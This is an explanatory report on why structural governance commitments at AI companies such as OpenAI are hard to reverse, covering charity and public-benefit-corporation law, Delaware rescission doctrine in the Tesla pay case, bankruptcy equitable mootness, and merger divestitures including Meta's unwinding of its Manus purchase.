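# Why structural commitments in AI governance are hard to undo

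## What a structural commitment is and what undoing one requires

A structural commitment is a promise that an organisation builds into who owns or controls it. Several AI companies have made such promises about safety and the public good. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit chooses the directors of the business it controls. At Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board.

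A policy is a weaker commitment than a structure. A company that publishes a rule about testing its models before release can rewrite the rule next month without anyone outside agreeing. To change the company's structure, its managers need the consent of a board, the shareholders, and sometimes a state official. The structure is harder to change even if the company is more sincere about its policies.

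Structures do change, though, usually through a deal. The deal takes legal effect at what lawyers call the closing, when money, shares or control change hands. After closing, courts, regulators and boards seldom restore the old structure, even where they have the power. This inertia can preserve either a safeguard or the removal of one.

### The legal forms and who can enforce them

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business. It has no shareholders, and its directors must use its money and powers for the purpose in its founding documents. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A purpose that broad gives no particular person a legal claim. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, where a minority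 of a college's trustees sued the majority, California's highest court explained that a charity's beneficiaries are ordinarily indefinite and so cannot enforce the trust themselves. The state attorney general enforces it for them. That role descends from the English king's law officers, who defended charities and other subjects that could not defend themselves, according to the draft restatement of charity law in The ALI Adviser.

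Standing is the right of a particular person or office to bring a particular claim. A charity's own directors often have it, as the trustees in *Holt* did, but donors rarely do. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent* lists three states with statutes that let donors sue over their gifts (Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina) and five more where courts have recently allowed such suits. Courts in Colorado, Pennsylvania, Utah and Virginia have mostly refused them. Neither California, where OpenAI is based, nor Delaware, where it is incorporated, has a statute that lets donors sue.

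OpenAI invented the capped-profit company and used the name for a new partnership, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The caps were terms of a contract, and the nonprofit had the clearest right to enforce them because it would receive the excess. Attorneys general, in turn, supervise the nonprofit.

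A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. To meet this duty, directors need only make an informed decision, free of personal interest, that is not one "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no enforceable duty to the people the benefit is meant to serve. The company must report on its progress to its stockholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public unless its charter requires it.

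Stockholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An ordinary company's stockholders face no such minimum when they sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. At the $852 billion valuation in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), 2% of OpenAI is about $17 billion of stock, so a listing would lower the minimum to $2 million and let many more investors sue.

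The PBC form is also fairly easy to adopt and to drop. A company adopts it by amending its charter, and Delaware's PBC rules set no special vote for dropping it, so the ordinary rules for amending a charter apply. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can therefore delete the public purpose, so it protects the public only as far as they want it to.

For that reason, who holds the votes often matters more. A controlling share class separates votes from money by giving most of the economic value to one kind of share and the right to choose the directors to another. OpenAI's nonprofit holds such a class, called Class N stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the business when the last restructuring closed, yet it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. The holder of such shares enforces the commitment by voting, without going to court. An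 outsider who objects to how the shares are voted still has to turn to the attorney general, who can ask whether the charity's directors are serving its purpose.

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, based its argument on these differences in enforcement. OpenAI was then planning to take control of the business away from the nonprofit. The signatories argued that two attorneys general could enforce the existing duty to the public, whereas only shareholders could enforce the duties of a PBC's board, and shareholders stand to make money if the board favours profit. OpenAI later changed the plan and left the nonprofit in control. In a later assessment, Not for Private Gain reported that the nonprofit had the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, a shared right to remove them, and approval rights over safety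 decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. These rights answer much of the letter's objection, but a structure settles little by itself, since giving the nonprofit the power to halt a release doesn't determine when it should use that power.

### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and in March 2019 it created a capped-profit arm to raise billions of dollars for computing and staff. On 28 October 2025 its board chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it had completed a second restructuring, the recapitalization (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, and employees and other investors received 47%. Delaware's attorney general had issued a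 statement of no objection, and California's told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator for a share listing, which gave it the option to go public without fixing a date. It has not yet listed. In a September interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). At the end of October the listing was reportedly planned for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*), and by 2 December, with Anthropic already on the Nasdaq, it was expected in the first half of that year (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*).

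OpenAI's recapitalization kept one structural commitment, the nonprofit's control, but ended another, the profit caps, which had lasted six and a half years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that every holder now has regular equity that grows in proportion to the company's value. OpenAI had left itself room for such a change in 2019, when it called itself "legally and personally" committed to its mission but warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

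### Legal and practical irreversibility

A change is legally irreversible when nobody has the legal power to reverse it, and practically irreversible when the people who have that power can't or won't use it.

A deal that has closed can be undone by agreement or by court order. To undo it by agreement, the board proposes new terms, and the people whose rights would change vote for them or sign. To undo it by court order, someone with standing must persuade a judge to order a remedy such as rescission or divestiture. Rescission cancels the transaction and restores what each side gave. Divestiture makes a buyer sell or spin off a business it acquired. Unwinding is the general term for returning the parties, as nearly as possible, to where they stood before the deal. Before closing, a court can use a simpler remedy, the preliminary injunction, which stops an act until the court can decide after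 a full trial whether it is lawful.

Charity law shows how little a legal power may be used. In most states the attorney general is responsible for enforcing the terms of restricted gifts, but Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, judges it virtually impossible for those offices to monitor how each charity handles such gifts. Brody, another scholar of charity law, writes that few attorneys general have both the funding and the inclination to enforce aggressively. Both scholars are describing ordinary charities, and OpenAI is an unusual one. California's attorney general said that his office had investigated its plans for a year and a half. But the investigation took place before closing, when a refusal would have left things as they were.

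Four things keep people from undoing a change that the law would let them undo: time limits; other people's reliance on the new arrangement; the merging of buildings, systems and staff; and control by those who would have to agree. Suppose, for example, that a charity merges its small hospital into a larger one across town, and that five years later state officials conclude the merger was a mistake.

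Claimants may be too late to sue. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, and under the doctrine of laches a court can reject a claim if the claimant's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. These limits apply to each claimant separately. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, lost his suit over its conversion in May 2026 because, as ABC News reported, the jury found that he had filed too late. The verdict ended his case but did not remove the powers of the attorneys general or OpenAI's own board.

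In those five years other people have also made decisions that depend on the merger. A bank has lent against the combined hospital's income, and surgeons have moved house to work there. If a court cancelled the deal, they would suffer for somebody else's mistake. Reliance is the legal term for what people have paid, built or given up because they took a structure to be settled. At OpenAI, those who have relied on the structure include employees and investors who hold, or have since bought, shares with no cap on returns.

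Changes to buildings and staff are a separate obstacle to undoing a merger. The merged hospital has closed one of its two maternity wards, sold the land and moved every patient's records onto one system. A judge can order it to split, but the smaller hospital that results will differ from the one that existed before the merger. This obstacle looks much weaker in OpenAI's case. Its capped-profit arm already employed most of the staff in 2019, and the recapitalization converted that arm into a PBC. The recapitalization mainly changed the rights attached to ownership, which are easier to rewrite than a hospital is to rebuild.

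The remaining way to undo a structural change is by agreement. No rule forbids this, but control matters most here. The merged hospital's board could vote to split the hospital up again, but the larger hospital chose most of that board. At OpenAI, the board approved the recapitalization unanimously, and at closing seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the business. Reversing the deal voluntarily would require the people who had just voted for it to change their minds. To restore the profit caps, they would probably also have to persuade shareholders to give up money.

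The four obstacles arise at different times. Control passes at closing, while deadlines, reliance and integration become obstacles over months or years. A quick challenge therefore has a better chance in court than a slow one, but it gets no more help from the people in charge.

People draw four conclusions from such cases. Some think completed deals should stand, because investors, employees and customers cannot plan around a structure that a court may later cancel. Others think courts and regulators have the tools to undo completed deals if they are willing to use them. A third group thinks the decision on whether to allow a deal must come before it closes, while refusing it would still cause little disruption. A fourth argues that certain structures, above all those that protect safety, should be hard to change from the start.

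## The view that completed deals should stand

People who think completed deals should stand argue that others rely on them. If a court might cancel a deal years later, everyone who lends to the new company, works for it or buys its shares has to allow for that risk, so banks charge more interest and investors pay less. The federal appeals judge Greenaway (2015) described the same reasoning for bankrupt companies in *In re One2One Communications, LLC*, where the argument is that investors are more willing to fund a rescue if they can rely on the court order that approves it.

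Another argument is that reversing a deal can be unfair, because the people who would bear the cost are often not the people who did wrong. Directors who misled their shareholders may have sold their shares and left by the time a court rules, while the employees and pension funds that now hold shares had no part in the deception.

Another argument is that judges are poor managers of companies. A judge learns about a company from the evidence two opposing sides choose to present, usually years after the events, and doesn't have to run the business afterwards. Undoing a merger can mean revisiting taxes, accounts, capital investments and dividends. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) lists all of these as possible obstacles to cancelling a deal. Company law already keeps judges out of most business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court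 won't second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome.

Most people who hold this view want courts to leave the deal in place but make the wrongdoer pay money, so that wrongdoers don't keep their gains.

### The rules that protect a closed deal

A defendant who relies on a statute of limitations only has to show that the claimant sued after the deadline. The court decides when the claim arose and whether anything paused the clock, such as the defendant hiding the facts. It doesn't consider whether the deal was lawful or whether the delay hurt anyone. Delaware courts generally allow three years to sue a director for breaching a fiduciary duty, the duty to put the company's interests ahead of the director's own. A fixed deadline can defeat a good claim, but it lets buyers and lenders know roughly when the risk of a suit has passed.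 Musk's suit against OpenAI failed because it was filed after a deadline of this kind.

Laches has no fixed period. Defendants must prove both that the delay was inexcusable and that it harmed them, such as through lost evidence or money spent in the meantime. A stockholder who sues two years after a merger may therefore succeed if little has changed, but fail if the company has spent those two years building a factory with the merged firms' money. Courts have traditionally not held laches against the government, a principle the US Supreme Court stated in 1824 in *United States v. Kirkpatrick*. A public official may therefore be able to sue after a delay that would bar a private claimant.

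Deadlines and laches can end a case before the court decides whether anyone did wrong. The limits on rescission apply later, once a claimant has proved wrongdoing and asks the court to cancel the deal. In Delaware, the claimant must show that rescission is a suitable remedy and that the court can put every party substantially back where it stood before the deal. Judges consider how much time has passed, how complex the deal was, how many of the shares the public now holds, and whether cancelling would be unfair to the defendants. The Delaware Supreme Court cited a 2010 case in which a judge found it impossible to rescind a complex property deal fairly after more than four years. Even when cancelling a deal is practical, a court may refuse if it thinks the result would be unjust.

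When a court can't undo a completed deal, it usually awards money instead. Suppose disloyal directors sell a company's subsidiary for $10 million when it is worth $14 million. By the time of the trial, it is worth $30 million and the buyer has absorbed it into its own business. Ordinary damages would be $4 million, the amount by which the price was too low. Rescission would return the subsidiary to the company and the $10 million to the buyer. If the court can't do that, it can award rescissory damages, which approximate the value of rescission in cash, here about $20 million.

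A court can award rescissory damages only if it finds that rescission is warranted but not feasible. Delaware's judges have been reluctant to award them, often because claimants haven't provided enough evidence of the amount. A court can also order disgorgement, which makes a disloyal director or officer give up a gain and doesn't require the court to restore anyone's earlier position. In *Valeant Pharmaceuticals v. Jerney*, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, made a company's former president return a $3 million bonus without asking whether that put him back where he had started.

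A separate rule protects good-faith purchasers. Someone who pays for property with no notice that the seller obtained it wrongfully can often keep it, and the victim has to seek money from the wrongdoer. Congress gave buyers in bankruptcy even stronger protection. Under section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, a good-faith buyer keeps the property even if a higher court later reverses the authorisation of the sale, unless a court had put the sale on hold. This applies even if the buyer knew about the appeal. Section 364(e) protects good-faith lenders in much the same way.

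### Elon Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla

*Tornetta v. Musk* tested the limits on rescission in a case where the paperwork, at least, was easy to reverse. In January 2018, six directors of the carmaker Tesla approved a grant of stock options to Musk, its chief executive, which let him buy shares later at that month's price. The grant had twelve parts, each covering shares equal to 1% of Tesla's stock at the time of the grant. To earn each part, Musk had to get Tesla to meet one target for market value and another for either revenue or profit. The market value targets rose from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion. In March, stockholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast, excluding the shares of Musk and his brother.

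A stockholder sued promptly on Tesla's behalf, about eleven weeks later, but the courts took much longer. The Court of Chancery held a trial in November 2022 and ruled in early 2024. By then Tesla had met the targets and Musk had earned every option.

The Court of Chancery found that Musk had controlled the deal, although he had only 21.9% of the votes. He sped up and slowed down the process as he wished, and the court saw no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the size of the grant. Because of his control, the directors had to prove that the grant was entirely fair to Tesla, the strictest test in Delaware company law. The stockholders' vote didn't relieve them of this burden, because Tesla had not told the stockholders about some of the directors' conflicts of interest or flaws in the process. The directors failed to prove fairness, and the court rescinded the whole grant.

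The court thought this grant was simple to unwind because Musk hadn't exercised any of the options, so no outsider had acquired the shares. The directors objected that rescinding it would leave him unpaid for almost six years of work. The court answered that his work had earned him tens of billions of dollars through the Tesla stock he already owned.

Tesla then sent its stockholders a copy of the court's opinion and held another vote in June 2024. Holders of a majority of the disinterested shares backed the grant, but the Court of Chancery refused to let a vote held after the trial overturn its ruling.

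On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the grant. The five justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had broken their duties, so they decided the appeal on the remedy alone. Their main reason was that rescission must return the defendant as well as the claimant to their original positions. A court could return the options to Tesla but not six years of work to Musk. The gains on his existing shares could not replace his pay, because Tesla had promised him new options in exchange for new work and those gains were not part of that bargain.

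The Supreme Court also disagreed with the Court of Chancery about who had to propose a less drastic remedy. The Court of Chancery had cancelled the entire grant partly because the defendants never suggested what a fair one would look like. It could not itself identify a "logically defensible delta" between an unfair grant and a fair one, which lends some support to the claim that judges are badly placed to make business decisions. The Supreme Court put the burden on the claimant, who had once proposed cancelling only the first three parts of the grant but had abandoned that argument, and who had never asked for rescissory damages or disgorgement. It therefore awarded $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a breach of rights. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025) values the pay package at more than $100 billion.

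Company lawyers have read the ruling broadly. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* treats both Musk's labour and Tesla's gains as things no court could undo. The justices relied much more on the labour. When the defendants argued that Tesla had grown too valuable to return to its 2018 bargaining position, the justices replied that this gave an incomplete picture. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, warned in a brief filed in the case that the Court of Chancery's narrow view of stockholder approval would invite wasteful lawsuits and harm Delaware's business climate (*In re Tesla Inc. Derivative Action*, 2025). The justices did not need to decide what effect the second stockholder vote had.

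The usual arguments for finality fit this case poorly. No bank or outside investor had bought the options. The defendants didn't argue that taxes or accounting made the grant hard to cancel, and they didn't dispute that cancelling it would reverse an 8% dilution of Tesla's shares. The ruling protected Musk, whom the trial court had found in breach of his duties. So a defendant's own work after a deal can be enough to prevent rescission, even when the claimant sued within weeks.

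But the ruling leaves other remedies open. The justices wrote that the trial court could have ordered a different remedy or a more limited rescission, even though the defendants had not raised alternatives. A claimant who presented evidence of what fair pay would have been might have recovered much of the grant's value.

### Equitable mootness in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy law has an even stronger form of finality. When a company reorganises under Chapter 11, a bankruptcy judge confirms a plan that settles what each creditor will receive and who will own the business. A creditor who thinks the plan is unlawful can appeal, but the company can carry out the plan in the meantime unless a court suspends it. Under the doctrine of equitable mootness, the appeals court may then dismiss the appeal without deciding whether the plan was lawful, if it finds that reversing the plan would cause too much harm.

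The name is misleading. A case is normally moot when a court can no longer give the claimant anything useful, but in these cases the court could still give some relief and declines to consider it. Judges created the doctrine, and no statute mentions it.

In the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Delaware, judges first ask whether the company has substantially carried out the plan. This means that most of the property involved has been transferred, the new management has taken over, and payments to creditors have begun. The judges then ask whether granting the appeal would make the plan collapse or would seriously harm outsiders who had good reason to rely on it. The party that wants the appeal dismissed has the burden of proof.

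The doctrine is easy to understand when a reorganisation is very large. The Third Circuit adopted it in 1996 in a case about Continental Airlines. Under the airline's plan, 53 bankrupt companies merged into it, and it took over leases and contracts worth more than $5 billion. Investors outside the case had relied on the confirmation order when they agreed to put in $450 million. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dismissed an appeal over the plan of the energy company Ultra Petroleum. According to Lowenthal (2022), it did so because the appellant had no stay, the company had substantially carried out the plan, and the court could find no practical way to help him. The court said that hearing the appeal would "throw the reorganization into chaos".

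One2One Communications was a much smaller company. Its plan involved a $200,000 investment, and it had seventeen unsecured creditors apart from insiders. The largest creditor, the printing company Quad/Graphics, had a claim of about $9.4 million and was the only one to object. It asked the bankruptcy court, the district court and the Third Circuit for a stay, and all three refused. On 21 March 2013, the day the plan took effect, One2One closed the transactions and started paying creditors. That June, the district court dismissed Quad's appeal as equitably moot.

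The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2015. Writing for the court, Greenaway pointed out that One2One had issued no publicly traded shares or bonds. It had hired staff and signed contracts with customers, but almost every company does so after a reorganisation. If this were enough to block an appeal, hardly any creditor who failed to obtain a stay could get a hearing.

Judge Cheryl Ann Krause agreed with the result but wrote separately from Greenaway to ask the court to reconsider the doctrine altogether. She wrote that companies "now rush to implement" their plans so that they can argue the appeal is moot. Two days before its plan took effect, One2One had told the district court that it would make this argument. Krause also cited an earlier case in which Samuel Alito, then a judge on the same court, found it disturbing that the electronics company Zenith had carried out most of its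 plan before the appellants received notice that a judge had confirmed it.

In Krause's view, the doctrine doesn't reliably save time either. Both sides had finished their written arguments on the lawfulness of One2One's plan by June 2013, but two years later the courts were still deciding whether to consider them. She preferred that courts decide the appeal first and consider other people's reliance when choosing a remedy. The Second Circuit, based in New York, did this in a 2005 case about Metromedia Fiber Network. It held that the bankruptcy court had been wrong to approve parts of the plan, but left the plan alone because undoing it would have been unfair. The appellants gained nothing, but later courts could follow the ruling on the law.

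Other judges on the Third Circuit disagreed with Krause. About a month later, a different panel dismissed an appeal in Tribune Media's bankruptcy as equitably moot, and Appellate Law NJ's *A Rebuttal on Equitable Mootness* (2015) presents that decision as an answer to her. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Third Circuit judges debate the future of equitable mootness*, every federal appeals court that hears bankruptcy cases has applied the doctrine. Hunt's *On Bankruptcy Appeals* (2024) argues that the doctrine's creators meant it for exceptional cases, but it has become the norm.

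Some recent rulings have narrowed the view that completed deals should stand. The ruling most critical of that view came from the Fifth Circuit in December 2024, in a case about the mattress maker Serta Simmons. In 2020 Serta had made a deal with some of its lenders that put them ahead of the others for repayment. Its later bankruptcy plan promised to cover the favoured lenders' losses if the excluded lenders sued them over the deal. Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules That Serta Simmons Uptier Violated Credit Agreement* (2025) explains that the court found that the deal breached Serta's loan agreement and struck this indemnity from the plan, although Serta had already substantially carried out the plan.

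The favoured lenders had relied on the indemnity, but the Fifth Circuit gave that reliance little weight. The court reasoned, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Serta’s (Un)Surprising Take on Equitable Mootness* (2025), that anyone who benefits from an unlawful term can say they would have acted differently without it. If that were enough to protect the term, the court reasoned, appeals courts would have no real power over bankruptcy plans. The judges also questioned whether the doctrine of equitable mootness exists, and added that in any case it could not be "a shield for sharp or unauthorized practices".

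In May 2025 the Third Circuit considered the Boy Scouts of America's bankruptcy plan, which had $1.4 billion in escrow. Krause, now writing for the majority, held that the appeals were not equitably moot. Judge Marjorie Rendell would have dismissed them all on that ground. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that most of the challengers lost anyway, because section 363(m) protected a sale on which the plan depended. So even where judges limit a doctrine they created, a statute can give a closed deal much the same protection.

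Equitable mootness has also survived in the Second Circuit, which upheld the dismissal of a creditor's appeal in September 2025 (Selendy Gay, *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Confirmation Appeal as Equitably Moot*, 2025). Maier, who surveyed decisions from several circuits, finds that the doctrine has come under closer scrutiny since Serta.

### Winning by closing fast

Krause's criticism also applies outside bankruptcy. If courts rarely undo a closed deal, people who doubt their deal is lawful have a reason to close it before anyone can stop them. That reason grows stronger the more firmly courts protect what happens after closing.

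Defenders of finality reply that opponents have other remedies. Before a deal closes, opponents can ask for a preliminary injunction or, in a bankruptcy case, a stay. After it closes, they can ask for money, and if a court takes away everything the wrongdoer gained, the wrongdoer has gained nothing by closing quickly.

Krause's own review of the cases gives some support to the reply about early orders. In every case since Continental in which the Third Circuit had upheld a finding of equitable mootness, the appellant had let the plan go ahead without filing a motion for a stay, then asked the court to undo it. It is reasonable to expect people to object while their objection would still cause others little disruption.

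However, a judge who rules on an early request has little time and incomplete evidence. Quad/Graphics asked promptly and repeatedly, and it still nearly lost its appeal. At Tesla, an injunction in 2018 would have stopped the grant before Musk had done much work for it, but a judge would have had to predict the result of a trial more than four years away. If judges are too cautious to block a deal early and the law then bars them from undoing it later, a wrongful deal survives without any court having approved it.

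The reply about damages is sound where the loss is financial, as long as the claimant asks for the right remedy and proves the amount. The Tesla claimant did neither and received one dollar. Damages work less well for structural commitments. A court could estimate the value of a share of a company's future profits that a charity wrongly gave up, but it would have no market price to start from if the charity had wrongly given up the power to halt an unsafe product. Most of the people whom that power protected would also have no standing to sue.

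For losses like that, a narrow order may work better than damages or full rescission. The Fifth Circuit removed one promise from Serta's plan and left the rest in force. Similarly, a court could in principle restore a charity's veto without cancelling anybody's shares. Investors would probably object that they had paid more for their shares because the veto was gone. That is a real cost to them, but the Fifth Circuit refused to treat that kind of argument as decisive.

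## The view that completed deals can be undone

People who think completed deals can be undone accept that courts and regulators rarely do it, but attribute this to reluctance rather than inability. Companies often sell parts of themselves, as when a conglomerate that needs cash sells a division it has run for thirty years, including its factories, staff and customers. If managers can do that to please shareholders, they argue, a court can order them to do it because the purchase was unlawful.

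In reply to the argument about reliance, people who hold this view also say that a buyer who closes a deal while a regulator is still investigating knows the risk and can offer a lower price to allow for it.

### US merger law

Merger law gives this view its best support. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and it applies to closed deals as well as planned ones. In a note for the OECD's *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022), the US government explained that its two merger agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), face no statute of limitations. Companies must notify the agencies of large deals in advance, but an agency that lets a deal through hasn't approved it and can still sue years later. The note cites a count of at least four such challenges since 2001. A merged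 company also can't defend itself simply by showing that it hasn't raised prices, because it may be behaving well only until the case is over.

When an agency proves a violation in a merger case, the court normally orders divestiture and resolves any doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. The court is trying to restore competition, and it doesn't have to protect the private interests of the company that broke the law. In the Tesla case, by contrast, Delaware company law put the burden on the claimant.

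Courts can undo a deal decades after it closes. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and the government sued in 1949. The Supreme Court ruled against du Pont in 1957 and in 1961 ordered it to give up all its General Motors shares. The two companies had never combined their factories, so the order only had to change who owned the stock.

States and private parties can seek divestiture too. In 1988 American Stores, which owned California's fourth-largest supermarket chain, bought the largest, Lucky Stores, for $2.5 billion. The FTC settled on condition that American sell some of its supermarkets, and gave final approval on 31 August. California sued the next day, arguing that the merger would harm shoppers in 62 cities. A federal appeals court held that the Clayton Act allowed divestiture only in the federal government's own cases. The U.S.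 Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *California v. American Stores Co* (1990). It held that the section of the Act that lets anyone threatened with a loss seek an injunction also lets a court order divestiture. American then settled with California and agreed to sell more than 150 supermarkets.

However, the ruling left these claimants in a weaker position than the federal government. They must prove that the merger threatens their own interests, and a court can deny them relief for laches, or unreasonable delay in suing.

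### Keeping merged businesses separate

Mergers are hard to undo largely because the merged company combines the two businesses. Regulators can prevent this with a hold-separate agreement, in which the buyer owns the acquired business but promises to run it independently while regulators investigate. American Stores had signed one with the FTC that required it to keep separate accounts and purchasing for Lucky, leave Lucky's executives in place and hold on to its warehouses. The two companies had formally merged in June 1988, but the trial judge found that they still operated separately and that the merger was therefore incomplete.

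The FTC used the same tool against Ottobock, a maker of artificial limbs, which bought its rival Freedom Innovations in September 2017. The law didn't require Ottobock to notify the agencies of the deal in advance. Between 2009 and 2013, deals exempt from advance notice made up nearly a fifth of the Justice Department's merger investigations, and nearly a quarter of those investigations led to a challenge. The FTC began investigating Ottobock almost at once and had an agreement by 19 December. Ottobock promised to restore Freedom's staff, products and locations. An outside monitor and a separate manager met FTC staff regularly to check that Freedom was still a working business.

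Three months of joint ownership had already had some effect. Managers at the two companies had told their sales teams that they were "aligned in our messaging". Ottobock later offered to sell part of Freedom, but the FTC refused because a buyer with only some of Freedom's assets would have been a weaker competitor than Freedom. It ordered Ottobock to sell the entire business, except possibly some artificial feet, and approved a buyer in December 2020.

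Courts have also ordered divestiture without an agreement of this kind. St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital group, bought a large medical practice on 31 December 2012, and the FTC and the state sued within three months. The court rejected St. Luke's offer to change its conduct and ordered it to give up the whole practice. The practice consisted mostly of doctors and their relationships with patients, so a court can order divestiture even when a business depends on its staff. If a company has already combined the two businesses, the FTC can make it separate them before selling one. It required the engineering firm Chicago Bridge & Iron to reorganise into two standalone divisions and sell one of them.

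Even so, a divestiture order doesn't guarantee that the separated business will survive. The FTC and the courts made ProMedica, an Ohio hospital group, give up a hospital near Toledo that it had acquired in 2010. A later owner closed it in 2023. Divestiture can also take many years. The US note to the OECD acknowledges that the government's case against El Paso Natural Gas lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court eight times before the company divested.

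### Divestitures in four industries

The private suit against JELD-WEN is the best evidence that a court can undo a merger long after the companies have combined. JELD-WEN makes doors and doorskins, the moulded panels that form the front and back of a hollow door. In 2012 it bought Craftmaster, one of its two competitors in doorskins. The Justice Department investigated the deal twice and took no action either time. Steves and Sons, a door maker that bought its doorskins from JELD-WEN, sued about four years after the deal closed. A federal judge in Virginia ordered JELD-WEN to sell a former Craftmaster factory in Pennsylvania, and the Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the order in February 2021. JELD-WEN sold the factory for $115 million in January 2025, more than twelve years after buying it.

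Few plaintiffs could do what Steves did. Agin, Torpey and Cook-Milligan (2021) write in *Jeld-Wen* that private suits for divestiture have rarely succeeded and are slow and expensive. Steves had an unusually strong reason to persist, since it couldn't make doors without doorskins.

Regulators in Europe have undone deals against the buyer's wishes as well. Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer, for about $8 billion. It closed the purchase in August 2021, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission made Illumina keep Grail separate and prohibited the merger in September 2022. It later fined Illumina €432 million for closing early, and in October 2023 it ordered Illumina to divest Grail. The FTC had also ordered a divestiture. In December 2023 a US appeals court found substantial support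 for the FTC's case but sent the order back because the FTC had applied the wrong legal test to part of Illumina's defence. Two days later Illumina announced that it would divest Grail anyway.

Illumina spun off Grail in June 2024 by giving most of Grail's shares to its own shareholders, so it didn't need to find a buyer. It left Grail with enough cash for about two and a half years. The market valued Grail at roughly half a billion dollars, a small fraction of what Illumina had paid.

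On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction over the deal. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the countries that had referred the merger to the Commission had no power to review it themselves. The Commission withdrew its decisions and the fine, but Grail remained independent. By then the separation was itself a completed deal. The ruling removed its legal basis in Europe but came too late to reverse it, so the regulators kept the result they wanted even though one of them had acted without authority.

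The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had clearer jurisdiction when it took on Facebook, now Meta, over Giphy, a library of short looping animations. Facebook bought Giphy in May 2020 for a reported $400 million, and the CMA ordered it to sell in November 2021. An appeal tribunal found a fault in the CMA's procedure, but the CMA reached the same decision in October 2022. Giphy had argued that nobody else would want to buy it, partly because young people thought its animations were out of fashion. Shutterstock, a picture library, bought it in 2023 for $53 million. Meta agreed to keep using Giphy in its apps, so Shutterstock had a large customer from the start.

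Governments can also undo deals on security grounds. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, took full control of Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor factory in Wales. Britain's investment-screening law, which came into force the following January, let ministers review earlier deals. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. Vishay, an American chipmaker, completed its purchase of the factory for $177 million in March 2024. Nexperia had reportedly paid about £63 million, so a forced sale doesn't always mean a loss. A chip factory is scarce and useful to several companies, whereas Giphy had little revenue and few obvious buyers.

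### Manus

China has since undone Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the company, for more than $2 billion. Meta said at the time that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China (Fortune, 2025).

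In April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta and Manus to unwind their deal. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta blocked Manus and its staff from its internal data at the start of June. Meta also stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects and told them to move existing work onto Meta's systems. Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. By mid-June its early investors were planning a $2 billion buyback, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026).

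On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. Its main former shareholders, including the technology group Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, had bought the shares back for $2 billion, a person close to the company told Caixin (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). By September it was operating under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) puts the company's reported value at about twice the buyback price two months earlier.

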